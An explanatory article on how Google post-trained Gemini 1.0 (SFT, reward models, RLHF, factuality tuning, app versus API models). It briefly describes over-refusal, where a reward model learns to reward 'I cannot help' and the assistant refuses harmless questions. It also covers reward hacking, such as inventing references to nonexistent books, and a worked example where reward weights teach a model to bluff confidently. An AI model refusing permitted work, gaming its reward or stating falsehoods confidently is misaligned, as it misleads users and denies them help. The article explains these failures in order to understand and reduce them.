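# Gemini 1.0 post-training and its targeted factuality behaviors

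## What was Gemini 1.0, and which version of its report describes the tuning?

Gemini 1.0 is a family of large language models that Google announced on 6 December 2023. Large language models are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time, and the Gemini models also accept images, audio and video as input. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, built them with other teams at Google. Gemini succeeded PaLM 2, Google's previous best model. On the day of the announcement, Google added Gemini to Bard, the chatbot it had launched earlier that year to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

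Google trained the models in two phases. Pre-training on a very large collection of web documents, books, code, images, audio and video gave them their knowledge and broad abilities. Post-training then made them useful to someone with a question. Part of post-training addressed language models' well-known tendency to produce fluent falsehoods. Google named three behaviors it wanted: answering accurately from memory, staying faithful to a text the user supplies, and acknowledging when a question cannot be answered. Most of what the public knows about this training comes from Google's technical report on Gemini, which exists in two rather different versions.

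### The models and their release

*Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), the launch post by the heads of Google and Google DeepMind, presented three sizes of Gemini 1.0: Ultra, the largest, for highly complex tasks; Pro, for a wide range of tasks; and Nano, an efficient model that runs on a phone. The technical report released the same day, *Gemini* (Google's Gemini Team, 2023), gave exact sizes only for Nano, which came in versions with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Nano learned by distillation, which means imitating larger Gemini models. *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public* (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press article, reported that Google declined to give a parameter count for Gemini at the launch press conference.

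Google released the sizes in stages:

- On 6 December 2023 a tuned version of Pro went into Bard, in English and in more than 170 countries and territories. Nano arrived on Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone the same day.
- On 13 December developers got access to Pro through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model. Google offered it in two places: Google AI Studio, a free web tool for prototypes, and Vertex AI, its paid cloud platform.
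- On 8 February 2024 Ultra reached the public in Gemini Advanced, a subscription service at $19.99 a month. Hsiao (2024), in *Bard becomes Gemini*, announced on the same day that Bard itself would now carry the name Gemini.

Ultra came late because Google was still completing safety checks and refining the model with more fine-tuning and human feedback, as Pichai and Hassabis wrote in December. Most of the benchmark records in the launch publicity were Ultra's, but the model people could use that winter was Pro. In both versions of the report, Google's before-and-after figures for factuality training are also for Pro.

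### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The model receives the words up to "is" and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Formally, it reduces the negative log likelihood,

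−log p(next token | all earlier tokens),

added up over the whole collection. Treat "Canberra" as a single token: a model that gave it a probability of 0.6 incurs a loss of 0.51, and at 0.9 the loss falls to 0.11. Repeated over an enormous amount of text, this produces a very good continuer of documents. It does not yet produce an assistant. A pre-trained model that receives a question may continue with the answer, or with four more questions, since web pages contain plenty of lists of questions.

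Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this down with examples. Someone writes a prompt asking for a one-sentence summary of an email, along with a good summary, and the model trains to reproduce that summary when given that prompt. The arithmetic can stay the same as in pre-training, but the text is now a smaller set of prompts with responses worth copying.

A reward model puts a number on how good a response is. Say that two responses explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue, and a human rater prefers response A to response B. The reward model, usually a language model itself, trains on many such judgments until its scores agree with them. The standard formula turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

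P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Google's descriptions of the Gemini tuning do not include a formula, so this is the textbook version and not necessarily Google's.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the model. The model receives a prompt, such as a request for a packing list for a week in Iceland, and writes several responses. The reward model gives 1.8 to a list with waterproof clothing and −0.4 to one with beachwear, and training makes responses like the first more probable. No human has to write the ideal list. But the method inherits the weaknesses of its scores, which matters for factual accuracy. If raters never check dates, a confident wrong date earns as much reward as a right one.

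### Why such a model hallucinates

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in its source. The tendency to hallucinate follows fairly directly from how pre-training works. For facts that occur thousands of times in the training data, such as the capital of Australia, the most likely continuation is also the true one. But the data might mention a minor nineteenth-century botanist only twice. The model has learned from millions of biographies that a date follows "was born on", but it has hardly any information about which date is right for this botanist. It therefore spreads its probability over many dates, and the software picks one. The resulting sentence reads exactly like a correct one. Pre-training also does little to encourage "I don't know", because biographies seldom continue that way.

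Eli Collins, a vice president of product at Google DeepMind, credited Gemini with much progress on factuality but still called factuality "an unsolved research problem", as quoted by Liedtke and O'Brien. In the conclusion of the December report, the Gemini Team also listed hallucinations among the limitations of language models.

Whether a response counts as a hallucination depends on where the answer is supposed to come from. In closed-book answering, the prompt contains no source and the model performs no search, so it must answer from its parameters. Google's example is the question of who is prime minister of India. Such an answer is judged by whether it is true. When the user supplies a text, the response is judged by whether it is faithful to that text. Suppose a user provides meeting notes that put a product launch on 14 May and asks for an email based on them. An email that gives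 this date is faithful even if the note-taker got it wrong. If the email also gives the product's correct price from memory, that addition is true but unfaithful, because the notes contain no price.

The two tasks also differ in difficulty. Google tested the Nano models on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people had typed into Google Search, once from memory and once with retrieved text. The smaller Nano model got 18.8% right from memory and 38.6% with the text; the larger one went from 24.8% to 46.5%. The December report also has these scores as fractions of Pro's, from which one can work out that Pro scored about 44% and 56%. So the retrieved text roughly doubled the smallest model's score and helped Pro much less. That is what one would expect if a bigger model stores more facts, though even Pro missed more than half of the questions when it worked from memory. (These scores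 measure correct answers on one benchmark. They do not show how often the models invented something in ordinary use.)

### Two texts under one title

The report of 6 December 2023 (hereafter "the December text") describes the tuning in about two of the 23 pages before its references. The description is in section 6, "Responsible Deployment", under the heading "Mitigations", right after a passage on filtering training data. Section 6.4.2 covers what Google then called instruction tuning, meaning SFT and RLHF together, and section 6.4.3 covers factuality. By placing the material there, Google presented tuning mainly as a way to reduce harm, with hallucination as one of the harms. The Gemini Team promised in a footnote to add more detail before Ultra became generally available.

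Google kept the promise by thoroughly rewriting the report. The revised *Gemini* adds a new section 6, "Post-Training Models", and "Responsible Deployment" becomes section 7. Factuality moves from the deployment section to section 5.1.6, among the evaluations of text ability. In the December version, section 5.1.6 compared human preferences for Gemini Pro and PaLM 2.

The later, longer version of the report can replace the earlier one on post-training in general, which it covers much more fully, but it has less detail on factuality. The Gemini Team kept the three behaviors and their test scores but dropped the sentence on how it had trained those behaviors and the description of the reward model's several parts. Anyone who wants to know how Google trained Gemini to be factual therefore needs both versions.

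| Topic | December text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and RLHF as the tuning methods | 6.4.2 | 6.3 |
| Four-stage pipeline | no | 6.3 |
| Separate models for the app and the developer API | no | 6.1, 6.2 |
| Multi-headed reward model | 6.4.2 | no |
| Definitions of the three factual behaviors | 6.4.3 | 5.1.6 |
| Special SFT datasets for those behaviors | 6.4.3 | no |
| Note that the factuality results involve no tools or retrieval | 6.4.3 | no |
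| Factuality scores with and without the special training | 6.4.3 | 5.1.6, some figures changed |
| Tuning for tool use, many languages and code | no separate account | 6.5 |
| Safety tuning with written principles | 6.4.2 | 7.3.2 |

### When the revised text appeared

The revised text probably dates from 8 February 2024, the day Google released Ultra. Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of the chatbot, wrote that day that Google had refined the underlying model with fine-tuning and human feedback, and referred readers to "our updated Gemini Technical Report" for the details. The revised text's introduction refers to Gemini and Gemini Advanced as the service "formerly known as Bard". Google introduced those names in the same announcement, so this wording can hardly have been public earlier. The revised text also describes Ultra's arrival on the developer platforms as still to come.

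Hsiao's link shows that an updated report existed in February, but not that every sentence and figure already had its present form. The revised text can be firmly dated only to April 2024, when it appeared as version 2 on arXiv, the open repository for research papers. Version 1 is the December text.

Later versions kept the new structure. Google's original web address for the report now leads to a copy of *Gemini* with a 2025 copyright line. Its abstract and introduction match the revised text on arXiv, including the two variants and the pointer to section 6 for post-training. Both texts also have a stray "ww" after a sentence at the start of the evaluation section. The December text is no longer at that address, but it is available in web archives and as version 1 on arXiv.

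### Did the December text describe separate app and API tuning?

The report Google released when it launched Gemini in December 2023 describes instruction-tuned Gemini models but does not divide them by product. The revised version introduces the terms "Gemini Apps models" and "Gemini API models" for two separately tuned lines, the first for Google's chatbot and the second for developers.

The mistake arises because people cite the report as a work of 2023, but a reader who follows the citation to arXiv, or to Google's own address, gets the revised text unless they ask for the first version. Google's launch posts add to the confusion because they mention tuning for the chatbot. *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* (Hsiao, 2023) announced Pro's arrival in Bard on 6 December and called the model there "a specifically tuned version of Gemini Pro". A Bard version therefore existed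 from the first day, but Google left it out of the technical report, and the phrase in the announcement doesn't explain how the tuning differed.

The tuned models behind the December benchmarks appear to be largely the ones that Google later called API models, not the version inside Bard. The revised text repeats many of the December results under new labels. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, the December text reports scores of 74.4% for the instruction-tuned Ultra and 67.7% for the instruction-tuned Pro. The revised text has the same two scores but labels them as results of post-trained Gemini API models. The translation results changed labels in the same way.

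The later version also relabels the factuality results from "Gemini Pro" to "Gemini API Pro", but here some of the numbers changed too, so the new label may not apply to the December experiment. Neither version attributes its before-and-after factuality figures to the chatbot's model, which was the one most members of the public were using.

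## How did Google turn the pre-trained model into an assistant?

Google tuned one line of Gemini models for its chatbot and another for developers, but it took both through the same four stages. The Gemini Team set them out in section 6.3 of the revised *Gemini*:

1. Google collected prompts like those that people write in real use.
2. It fine-tuned the pre-trained model on example responses to such prompts (SFT).
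3. It gathered human judgments of different responses and trained a reward model on them.
4. It trained the model further with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores (RLHF).

Google's process is close to the standard recipe. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, train a reward model on human preferences, and optimize the first model against the reward model. Google lists prompt collection as a separate stage because the other three stages all use the prompts.

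The account is about a page long. It omits formulas, dataset sizes and the name of the reinforcement learning algorithm, as does the shorter account in the December text. The formulas below therefore come from the research literature. There is some evidence that Google used the standard formula for the reward model, and it's a reasonable guess that it used standard formulas for the other stages too.

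### Prompts and example responses

Google uses "prompt" to mean the user's latest message and any conversation before it. Outside vendors wrote some of the prompts, and Google licensed others from third parties. It also generated some synthetically, which usually means that a language model wrote them. The team wanted the prompts to cover a wide range of uses, in both single questions and longer conversations.

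The choice of prompts limits which cases the later training stages cover. Suppose the collection has thousands of questions about novels but none about a novel that doesn't exist. Then nobody writes an example response pointing out that there is no such book, no rater compares that response with an invented plot summary, and the reinforcement learning never includes the case. The model may still handle such a question well, but only by generalizing from other examples.

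For the second stage, Google needed a good response to each prompt. It calls these responses demonstration data. Human experts wrote some of them, and a model generated others, some of which people revised or reviewed. Apparently, some of the demonstration data went into training without any human having read it, though the revised text doesn't give the amount. An unread response can contain a hallucination, and SFT will train the model to imitate it like any other example.

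Synthetic examples are safest when a program can check them. If a prompt asks for exactly 100 words, software can count them, and Google generated data for such instructions by prompting a model and editing the responses until they met the requirement. A program can't check a fact such as a botanist's date of birth as easily.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the usual training objective for SFT. It is the pre-training loss again, but only the tokens of the response count:

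L_SFT = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the example response. If the response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. Training raises those probabilities. Since the prompt's own tokens don't count, the model learns to answer questions and gets no practice in writing them.

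This formula does not measure truth. If the example contains the year 1848, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to "1848". The calculation is the same when the example contains the word "large" and the model gave a higher probability to "big", so a factual error and a harmless difference in wording can produce the same loss.

SFT mainly changes the form of the output. Lambert shows this with the untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. The model had learned the fact in pre-training but had not learned to stop after giving the answer.

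### Training a model to score responses

In the third stage, Google collected several candidate responses to the same prompt and asked human raters to judge them. Raters indicated which responses they preferred, and they also commented on or rated individual responses. The Gemini Team explained that for many capabilities it is easier to rank responses than to write an ideal one.

Another reason to compare responses is that human ratings are slow, costly and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. One rater may give a response 7 out of 10 and another may give it 5, but the two may well agree on which of two responses is better. A reward model trained on these comparisons avoids the cost of human ratings because it can score millions of responses that no human will see.

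The argument about sonnets is weaker for factual accuracy, because a rater can't pick the right date without looking it up. When both responses are false, a rater comparing them must still choose one, and the reward model learns to score that falsehood above the other. Rating each response separately lets the rater mark both as wrong, so this kind of feedback may be more useful for factuality. Google collected feedback on factuality, among other criteria, but didn't specify which kind of feedback it used.

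The usual training objective for comparisons builds on the formula for P(A preferred to B) in the previous section. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes it out as a quantity to maximize. With the sign reversed, it is a loss:

L_RM = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)))],

where y_w is the response that the rater preferred, y_l is the other one, and r is the reward model's score. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference counts, so scores of 102 and 101 are as good as 2 and 1.

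This formula is known as the Bradley-Terry model, and Google probably used it for Gemini. *Gemma* (2024) is the technical report on a family of small open models that Google DeepMind built from its Gemini research. It says that the team collected pairs of preferences from human raters and trained its reward function under the Bradley-Terry model "similarly to Gemini". This is fairly strong evidence of how Google used comparisons, but it doesn't show how Google used ratings of single responses, which do not fit into a formula for pairs.

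Google also found that the value of the feedback depended greatly on which prompts it chose and how it sampled the candidate responses. It gave no example, but the reason is easy to see. If two candidates are nearly identical, the rater's choice is nearly random. If one is gibberish, the choice is obvious and the reward model learns little from it. And if every candidate contains the same wrong date, the rater can't choose one with the right date.

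Google applied SFT to saved copies of the model from the later part of pre-training, then used the result as the starting point for both the reward model and RLHF. This detail appears only in the appendix of the revised text, in Ultra's model card (a standard summary sheet for a model). Starting both from the fine-tuned model is common practice. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the usual reward model as the fine-tuned model with a small extra output layer, called a head, that produces a score.

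So the reward model starts with roughly the same knowledge as the model whose responses it will score, which limits how well it can judge facts. If the model did not reliably learn the botanist's date of birth in pre-training, neither did the reward model, and only the raters' feedback can supply the missing information. The reward model can more easily learn general signs of unreliability, such as very precise claims about obscure people.

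### Reinforcement learning and the feedback loop

The fourth stage is RLHF on the collected prompts. The standard method doesn't use the reward model's raw score. It subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of SFT. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* gives the resulting reward for a single response as

r(x, y) − β · [log p_new(y | x) − log p_SFT(y | x)].

Here p_new is the response's probability under the model being trained, p_SFT is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response five times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 5, or about 0.16. A response that scored 0.50 would then count for 0.34.

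Developers use the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and it works best on responses similar to those that raters have seen. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, and without a safeguard it may find strange responses that score well but that no human would like, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Neither version of *Gemini* mentions such a penalty, so readers can't tell whether Google used one or relied on another safeguard.

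Google did describe a different remedy, which is to keep updating the reward model. The revised text describes RLHF as an iterative process in which reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the limits of what the reward model can judge, and new evaluations and data then improve the reward model. For example, if raters tend to like responses with references, the reward model learns to score references highly, and the model might start adding references to books that don't exist. Google would then show these new responses to raters, some of whom would look for the books and mark the responses down, and the next reward model would be trained on those ratings. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes the same loop as a general technique.

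The loop can only correct problems that someone notices, so in the example it fails if the raters don't look for the books. Google did not report how many times it repeated the loop for Gemini 1.0 or how much checking the raters did.

The Gemini Team also used models as judges, building automated evaluators that imitate human preferences to guide development and monitor the products after release. A caption in the same section mentions "human-AI feedback", although the text on the reward model refers only to human raters. Google DeepMind gave more detail for Gemma, where a larger model compared the tuned model's responses with those of a baseline, partly to guard against reward hacking.

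### Balancing helpfulness, factuality and safety

The four stages can train a model toward competing goals. Declining every risky question would make it safe but not very useful, while a model that answers everything stops being helpful when it makes something up. Google discusses this balance most specifically in section 6.4.2 of the December text.

Google tested different data mixtures, meaning different proportions of each kind of example, on smaller models first. It measured both helpfulness and the reduction of harms, and reported that the results carried over well to larger models. A developer might, for instance, train one small model with 5% safety examples and another with 15% to see how much the additional safety examples reduce helpfulness. Repeating the experiment on Ultra would be far more expensive.

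Google also observed that the quality of tuning data matters more than its quantity, "especially for larger models". It gave no figures for this and cited two earlier papers, one of them Meta's on Llama 2. This observation is in slight tension with the tests on small models, because if quality matters more as models grow, the best mixture for a small model may not be quite the best for a large one. Google's claim that the results "generalize well" may still be true, but it published nothing that would let anyone check.

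The revised text contains neither of these statements about tuning. It still has similar statements about pre-training data, and a general remark that careful data curation is critical at every stage of post-training.

Google found it critical to train the reward model on both examples in which the better response is "I cannot help with that", for safety reasons, and examples in which the better response is a helpful one. Without the second group, the reward model could learn to give the phrase a high score wherever it appears, and reinforcement learning would then teach the assistant to refuse harmless questions. The same danger applies to hedging, Google's term for acknowledging that a question has no answer. A response such as "I cannot tell from this document" resembles a refusal, so the reward model has to learn to prefer it only when the document doesn't contain the answer.

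The reward model is the part of the recipe that bears most directly on factuality. Google wrote that it trained "a multi-headed reward model" by optimizing several objectives together, using "a weighted sum of reward scores" for helpfulness, factuality and safety. A multi-headed reward model has one shared network and several output layers, or heads, each producing its own score. One head could score helpfulness, another factuality and a third safety.

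Google's sentence leaves unclear where the weights apply. There are at least three possibilities:

- The weights could combine the three scores into the single reward that RLHF uses. A low weight on factuality would then mean that the reward model may recognize a false answer but that the falsehood costs the answer little.
- They could combine three training losses, one for each head. A low weight on factuality would then produce a factuality head that is worse at recognizing false answers, and Google would need some other rule for combining the scores during RLHF.
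- They could combine the scores while the reward model trains, so that the weighted total, and not each score separately, has to match the raters' overall preferences. This is the most literal reading of the sentence.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter under the first possibility. A user asks when a little-known composer first visited Vienna. The model can confidently give a false date, or it can admit that it doesn't know. Suppose the heads score the two responses as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

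| Response | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false date | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| "I cannot tell" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The first set of weights gives the false date a higher total score than the honest response, so RLHF will teach the model to bluff, while the second set reverses the ranking. The reward model's individual scores for each response are the same in both cases, and it correctly rates the date as probably false. Because the safety scores are equal, the ranking depends only on the other two weights. The false date scores higher whenever the weight on helpfulness is more than four-thirds of the weight on factuality.

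The drift penalty determines how far such a difference in reward changes the model's behavior. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* gives the solution that ideal training would reach:

p_new(y) ∝ p_SFT(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

If these are the only two responses and the model gives the false date 90% of the time after SFT, then with β at 0.1 and the weights that favor honesty, the advantage of 0.22 multiplies the odds of "I cannot tell" by e^2.2, or about 9. The model then admits ignorance 50% of the time instead of 10%. With the other weights, the share falls from 10% to just under 6%. Even the weights that favor honesty leave a lot of bluffing if the penalty is strong and the starting model bluffs often, which is one reason to include honest examples in the SFT data as well.

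(Real reward scores don't come on a tidy scale from 0 to 1. If one head's scores vary ten times as much as another's, that head will dominate the total even with a smaller weight, unless the developer rescales them.)

Google published neither the weights nor the scales. The revised text no longer mentions the weighted sum or the heads, but the model card says that Google changed the architecture during post-training "to support the training of multi-objective reward models for RLHF". So Google presumably kept some version of the design, at least for Ultra. The revised section on post-training also says in general terms that Google designed its recipes to balance creativity, factuality, safety and other goals.

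### Safety examples written with policy texts

Google explained in more detail how it made its training data for safety. It listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech, medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behavior, and assembled prompts likely to provoke them. Policy experts and engineers wrote some of these prompts, and language models wrote others from keywords. The revised text adds that Google also used prompts that had proved effective in automated attacks on the model.

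Google then needed good responses to these prompts, and in large numbers. It used a method "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, a technique from the AI company Anthropic in which a model revises its own responses according to written principles. Google's principles were variants of its content policies, which it called "constitutions". The process might go like this for a user who asks whether it is safe to stop taking a blood pressure drug:

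1. The model writes a draft, which says that stopping after a month is fine.
2. It receives the draft again with a passage of policy text, for example that medical claims need good support, and writes several revisions.
3. It compares the revisions and chooses the one that best fits the policy, perhaps one that mentions the risks of stopping suddenly and recommends asking a doctor.
4. The user's question and the chosen revision become an SFT example.

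Google used different constitutions for different types of harm. It encouraged the model to take a neutral point of view on elections and other controversies. It also collected human preferences on safety prompts and added them to the general training data for the reward model.

The method works well for rules that a model can check by reading the response, such as not taking sides in an election. A model can't check whether a composer visited Vienna in 1791 this way, because if it got the date wrong in its draft, it has no new information when it revises. Policy texts can make a model more cautious about such claims, but they can't supply the facts.

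In the December text, Google stated that, for Gemini Pro, the recipe mitigated a majority of the text harms Google itself had identified, "without any perceptible decrease on response helpfulness". It gave no numbers. The revised text doesn't repeat the claim. In that version, Google reported that policy violations had fallen over time, again without numbers, and named medical advice and harassment as areas with particular room for improvement.

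Google found that text-only safety examples were ineffective when a harmful prompt combined text with an image, so it had to create separate examples for that case. The safe behavior the model had learned from text did not transfer to the new kind of input. Something similar could happen with factual behaviors, so a model that has learned to admit ignorance about a document may not do so about a photograph.

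### Evidence that the tuning helped

Google published three sets of results on the general effect of tuning, and they differ in how much they prove. In the December text it compared the tuned Gemini Pro with the version of PaLM 2 that it offered to developers. Human raters saw a response from each model to the same prompt, without knowing which was which. They preferred Gemini Pro as follows:

| | Creative writing | Following instructions | Safety |
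|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of Gemini Pro | 65.0% | 59.2% | 68.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 62.9% to 67.1% | 57.6% to 60.8% | 66.0% to 70.8% |

All three intervals lie well above 50%, so the preference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Google didn't state the number of ratings, but if each counts as an independent yes-or-no vote, intervals this narrow imply roughly 2,000 ratings for creative writing, 3,600 for instruction following and 1,400 for safety.

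However, the win rates are weak evidence that the tuning helped. Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 also differ in their pre-training, and the comparison can't separate the effect of pre-training from that of tuning. An untuned Gemini Pro would have been a better baseline. The comparison also has no category for factuality, and a rater may well prefer a vivid response with a mistake in it. Google removed these win rates from the revised text.

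Google published two comparisons that isolate part of the tuning, both on images. One used benchmarks of questions about images to compare the pre-trained Ultra with the same model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Scores rose from 74.5% to 77.8% on natural images, from 76.6% to 79.5% on science diagrams, and from 77.9% to 80.3% on infographics. They rose by less than a point on two tests of reading text in images and documents, and stayed at 80.8% on charts. Google's explanation for the larger gains is that the tuned model follows instructions better, so it most likely words its answers more like the reference answers. If so, SFT improved the form of the answers more than the model's understanding of the images.

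The other comparison measured the effect of RLHF. Google had raters compare responses from two versions of the chatbot's Pro model, one with SFT alone and one with SFT and RLHF, on image-understanding tasks. It converted each rating to a number between −1.5 and 1.5, where 0 is a tie, and averaged them into a side-by-side (SxS) score. The version with RLHF came out ahead by 0.223 ± 0.06. When Google compared Gemini Pro in its chatbot with the older Bard, which ran on PaLM 2, the gain on coding prompts was 0.19. RLHF therefore improved image tasks about as much as a new generation of model with newer tuning improved coding, though scores from such different tasks are only roughly comparable.

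This is the clearest evidence for RLHF in either version of *Gemini*, since the two models differed only in that stage. It shows that raters preferred the responses from the model trained with RLHF. Google reported no comparable figure for text, and no figure that separates RLHF's effect on factual accuracy from SFT's.

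## How did tuning differ between the consumer app and the developer API?

The Gemini Apps and Gemini API models shared their pre-training and the four tuning stages, so they differ in their data, tools and surrounding software. Nearly everything known about these differences comes from the revised *Gemini* paper.

Google tested the app's models mainly by asking people which of two responses they preferred, and tested the API models mainly on academic benchmarks. It never published scores for both sets of models on the same test, so it is hard to say which tuning worked better.

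### What each product needed

Chatbot users often ask for changes to a previous response, and a request such as "make it shorter, and mention the hotel" makes sense only with the earlier conversation. Google named understanding such requests as one of the challenges of conversational AI, along with keeping responses safe, factually grounded and helpful, and using outside tools. When Pro arrived in Bard in December 2023, Hsiao wrote that Google had tuned it for "understanding, summarizing, reasoning, coding and planning", a list that did not include factual accuracy.

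The API models had to support both conversations and uses that involve no conversation. Suppose a company sends a model 10,000 invoices and its software reads the due date from each response. If an invoice has no due date, the software needs a fixed reply such as "none", and a friendly paragraph about the missing date might crash it. A chatbot user would probably prefer the paragraph, though both replies are honest.

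This example is invented. Google gave its reasons only in general terms and didn't publish how the mix of prompts differed between the consumer app and the developer API.

### The system around the app's model

In the revised text, Google distinguished the app's core model from the system around it, which controls how the model uses tools and how the app filters, ranks and displays responses. This matters because people who complain about a chatbot's mistake have seen the output of the model and the system together.

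Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* explains the process in more detail. The model drafts several responses to a prompt. It can draw on Google Search, on extensions that connect it to other Google services and, for subscribers, on uploaded files. A safety check then removes drafts that break Google's policies, and the system ranks the rest by quality and shows the user the best. (Google last updated this overview in July 2024, so the app may have worked somewhat differently when Gemini 1.0 was new.)

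Ranking alone could change how often users see a falsehood. If a model puts a wrong date in 30% of its drafts, its errors are independent, and the system always picks a correct draft when one of three has the right date, users see a wrong date only 2.7% of the time. If the ranking is based only on style, they see one 30% of the time. In practice, ranking for correctness would help less than in this example, because a model that never learned the date will get it wrong in most of its drafts. Google didn't explain how its ranking treats facts.

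Retrieval can also introduce errors. Google acknowledged that the model may search for the wrong thing, misread the results or use them badly in its response. Bard had a "Google it" button to help users check responses, but it didn't prevent these errors.

The developer API had more settings than the consumer app. Before Ultra's general release, Google let outside groups test an API version of it. The safety filters were on by default, but groups that connected their own software could weaken or turn off some of them. These groups could also change the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Two products built on the same API model could therefore make factual errors at different rates.

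### How the models used tools

Google treated tool use as a form of programming in both lines, because the pre-trained models were already good at writing code. Whenever the model needs a tool, it writes a block of code that calls it. Suppose a user wants a Friday flight to Lisbon and a hotel they can reach before midnight:

1. The model writes code that searches for flights.
2. The system runs the code and gives the results back to the model.
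3. The model reads the arrival times and writes more code, this time to search for hotels with a late check-in.
4. The system runs that code too, and the model writes its response from both sets of results.

The model can change its next step based on earlier results, such as trying Saturday if there are no flights on Friday. It can also combine several tools in one block of code, for example by passing an address from a map search to a hotel search.

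The app's tools were mostly Google's own services, including Maps, YouTube, Flights, Hotels and the Workspace office programs. On an internal set of tasks such as planning trips and finding videos, excluding ties, people preferred models with tools to models without them 78% of the time. Google didn't report the share of ties, which could matter a lot. If half of all comparisons were ties, the models with tools would have won 39% of the total and lost 11%. Google had also chosen tasks on which tools were likely to help.

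For the API line, Google measured correct answers. It took an early version of API Pro and fine-tuned it further on examples of tool use, with programming and search as the tools:

| Benchmark | Content | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 69.7% | 80.1% |
| MATH | Competition math | 30.7% | 41.8% |
| Natural Questions | Questions typed into Google Search | 59.0% | 68.0% |
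| Realtime QA | Questions about current events | 39.2% | 70.8% |

The last two rows concern factuality. With tools, the share of wrong answers fell by about half on Realtime QA, from 60.8% to 29.2%, but by less than a quarter on Natural Questions. This makes sense because a model may well have learned during pre-training who wrote a famous novel, but it can't have learned last week's news, and tuning for accurate recall can't supply that missing information.

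There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. The model with tools also had extra training, and Google didn't test that training with the tools switched off. The 59.0% on Natural Questions is also much higher than the roughly 44% that Pro scored from memory in the test of the Nano models, and Google didn't explain why. The difference may come from fine-tuning or from different prompting or scoring, so it would be unwise to compare the 68.0% with scores from other tests.

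### Languages

Google extended the chatbot from English to more than 40 languages largely by translating English training data and adapting it to other cultures. In Google's example, "president of the United States" becomes the Japanese for "prime minister of Japan".

Localizing an English prompt can make its original response false. For example, if a question about who the president is becomes one about the prime minister, the name in the response has to change too. Google didn't describe how it checked localized examples.

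For the API models, Google experimented with prompts and responses that people had written in other languages, and with automatic translations of English ones. It first filtered out examples that make little sense in translation, such as a request for a poem in iambic pentameter or a puzzle about the letters in an English word. At least three human raters then judged each translated pair, and Google kept the pair if a majority found the translation accurate. Because the raters were judging the translation, a false English response would pass if it was translated accurately.

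The tests of the two lines have little in common. Google compared the chatbot running on Gemini Pro with the older Bard and its earlier tuning recipe. The side-by-side (SxS) scores modestly favored Gemini in all five languages Google reported, ranging from 0.10 in German to 0.17 in Brazilian Portuguese, out of a maximum of 1.5. Coding scores improved more clearly in the same languages, by 13.8% to 23.2%.

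Google tested API Ultra on translation instead. On an automatic measure of translation quality, it scored 74.4 on a 2023 benchmark, compared with 73.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 72.7 for the large version of PaLM 2. These results don't show whether localization or filtered translation is the better way to train a model, because the tasks and comparison models differ.

### Instructions, code and images

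Google collected examples of many kinds of instructions for both the consumer app and the developer API but published results only for the app. It wrote difficult prompts containing from one to dozens of instructions, and raters checked whether each response followed each instruction.

| | PaLM 2, post-trained | Gemini (with Pro) | Gemini Advanced (with Ultra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual instructions followed | 59.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |
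| Responses that followed every instruction | 25.5% | 38.5% | 54.1% |

The second row is much lower because a response fails if it misses even one instruction. If a model follows each instruction 87.4% of the time and its failures are independent, it will satisfy a prompt with five instructions only 51% of the time. *Gemini* similarly explains that the failures were spread over many responses rather than concentrated in a few.

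These scores are some of the best evidence that the app improved, but they can't separate the effect of the new tuning from that of the new pre-trained model. They also have little to do with factual accuracy. If a user asks for three short paragraphs about a composer, with a mention of Vienna and no bullet points, a response can follow every instruction and still give the wrong year for the composer's visit to Vienna.

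For coding, Google again had people compare responses. Gemini Advanced, which used Ultra, beat the chatbot with Pro by a side-by-side (SxS) score of 0.13, while the chatbot with Pro had beaten the older Bard by 0.19. The API models' coding results are the HumanEval scores mentioned earlier. Ultra did better than Pro in both products, but a preference score can't be converted into a share of solved problems.

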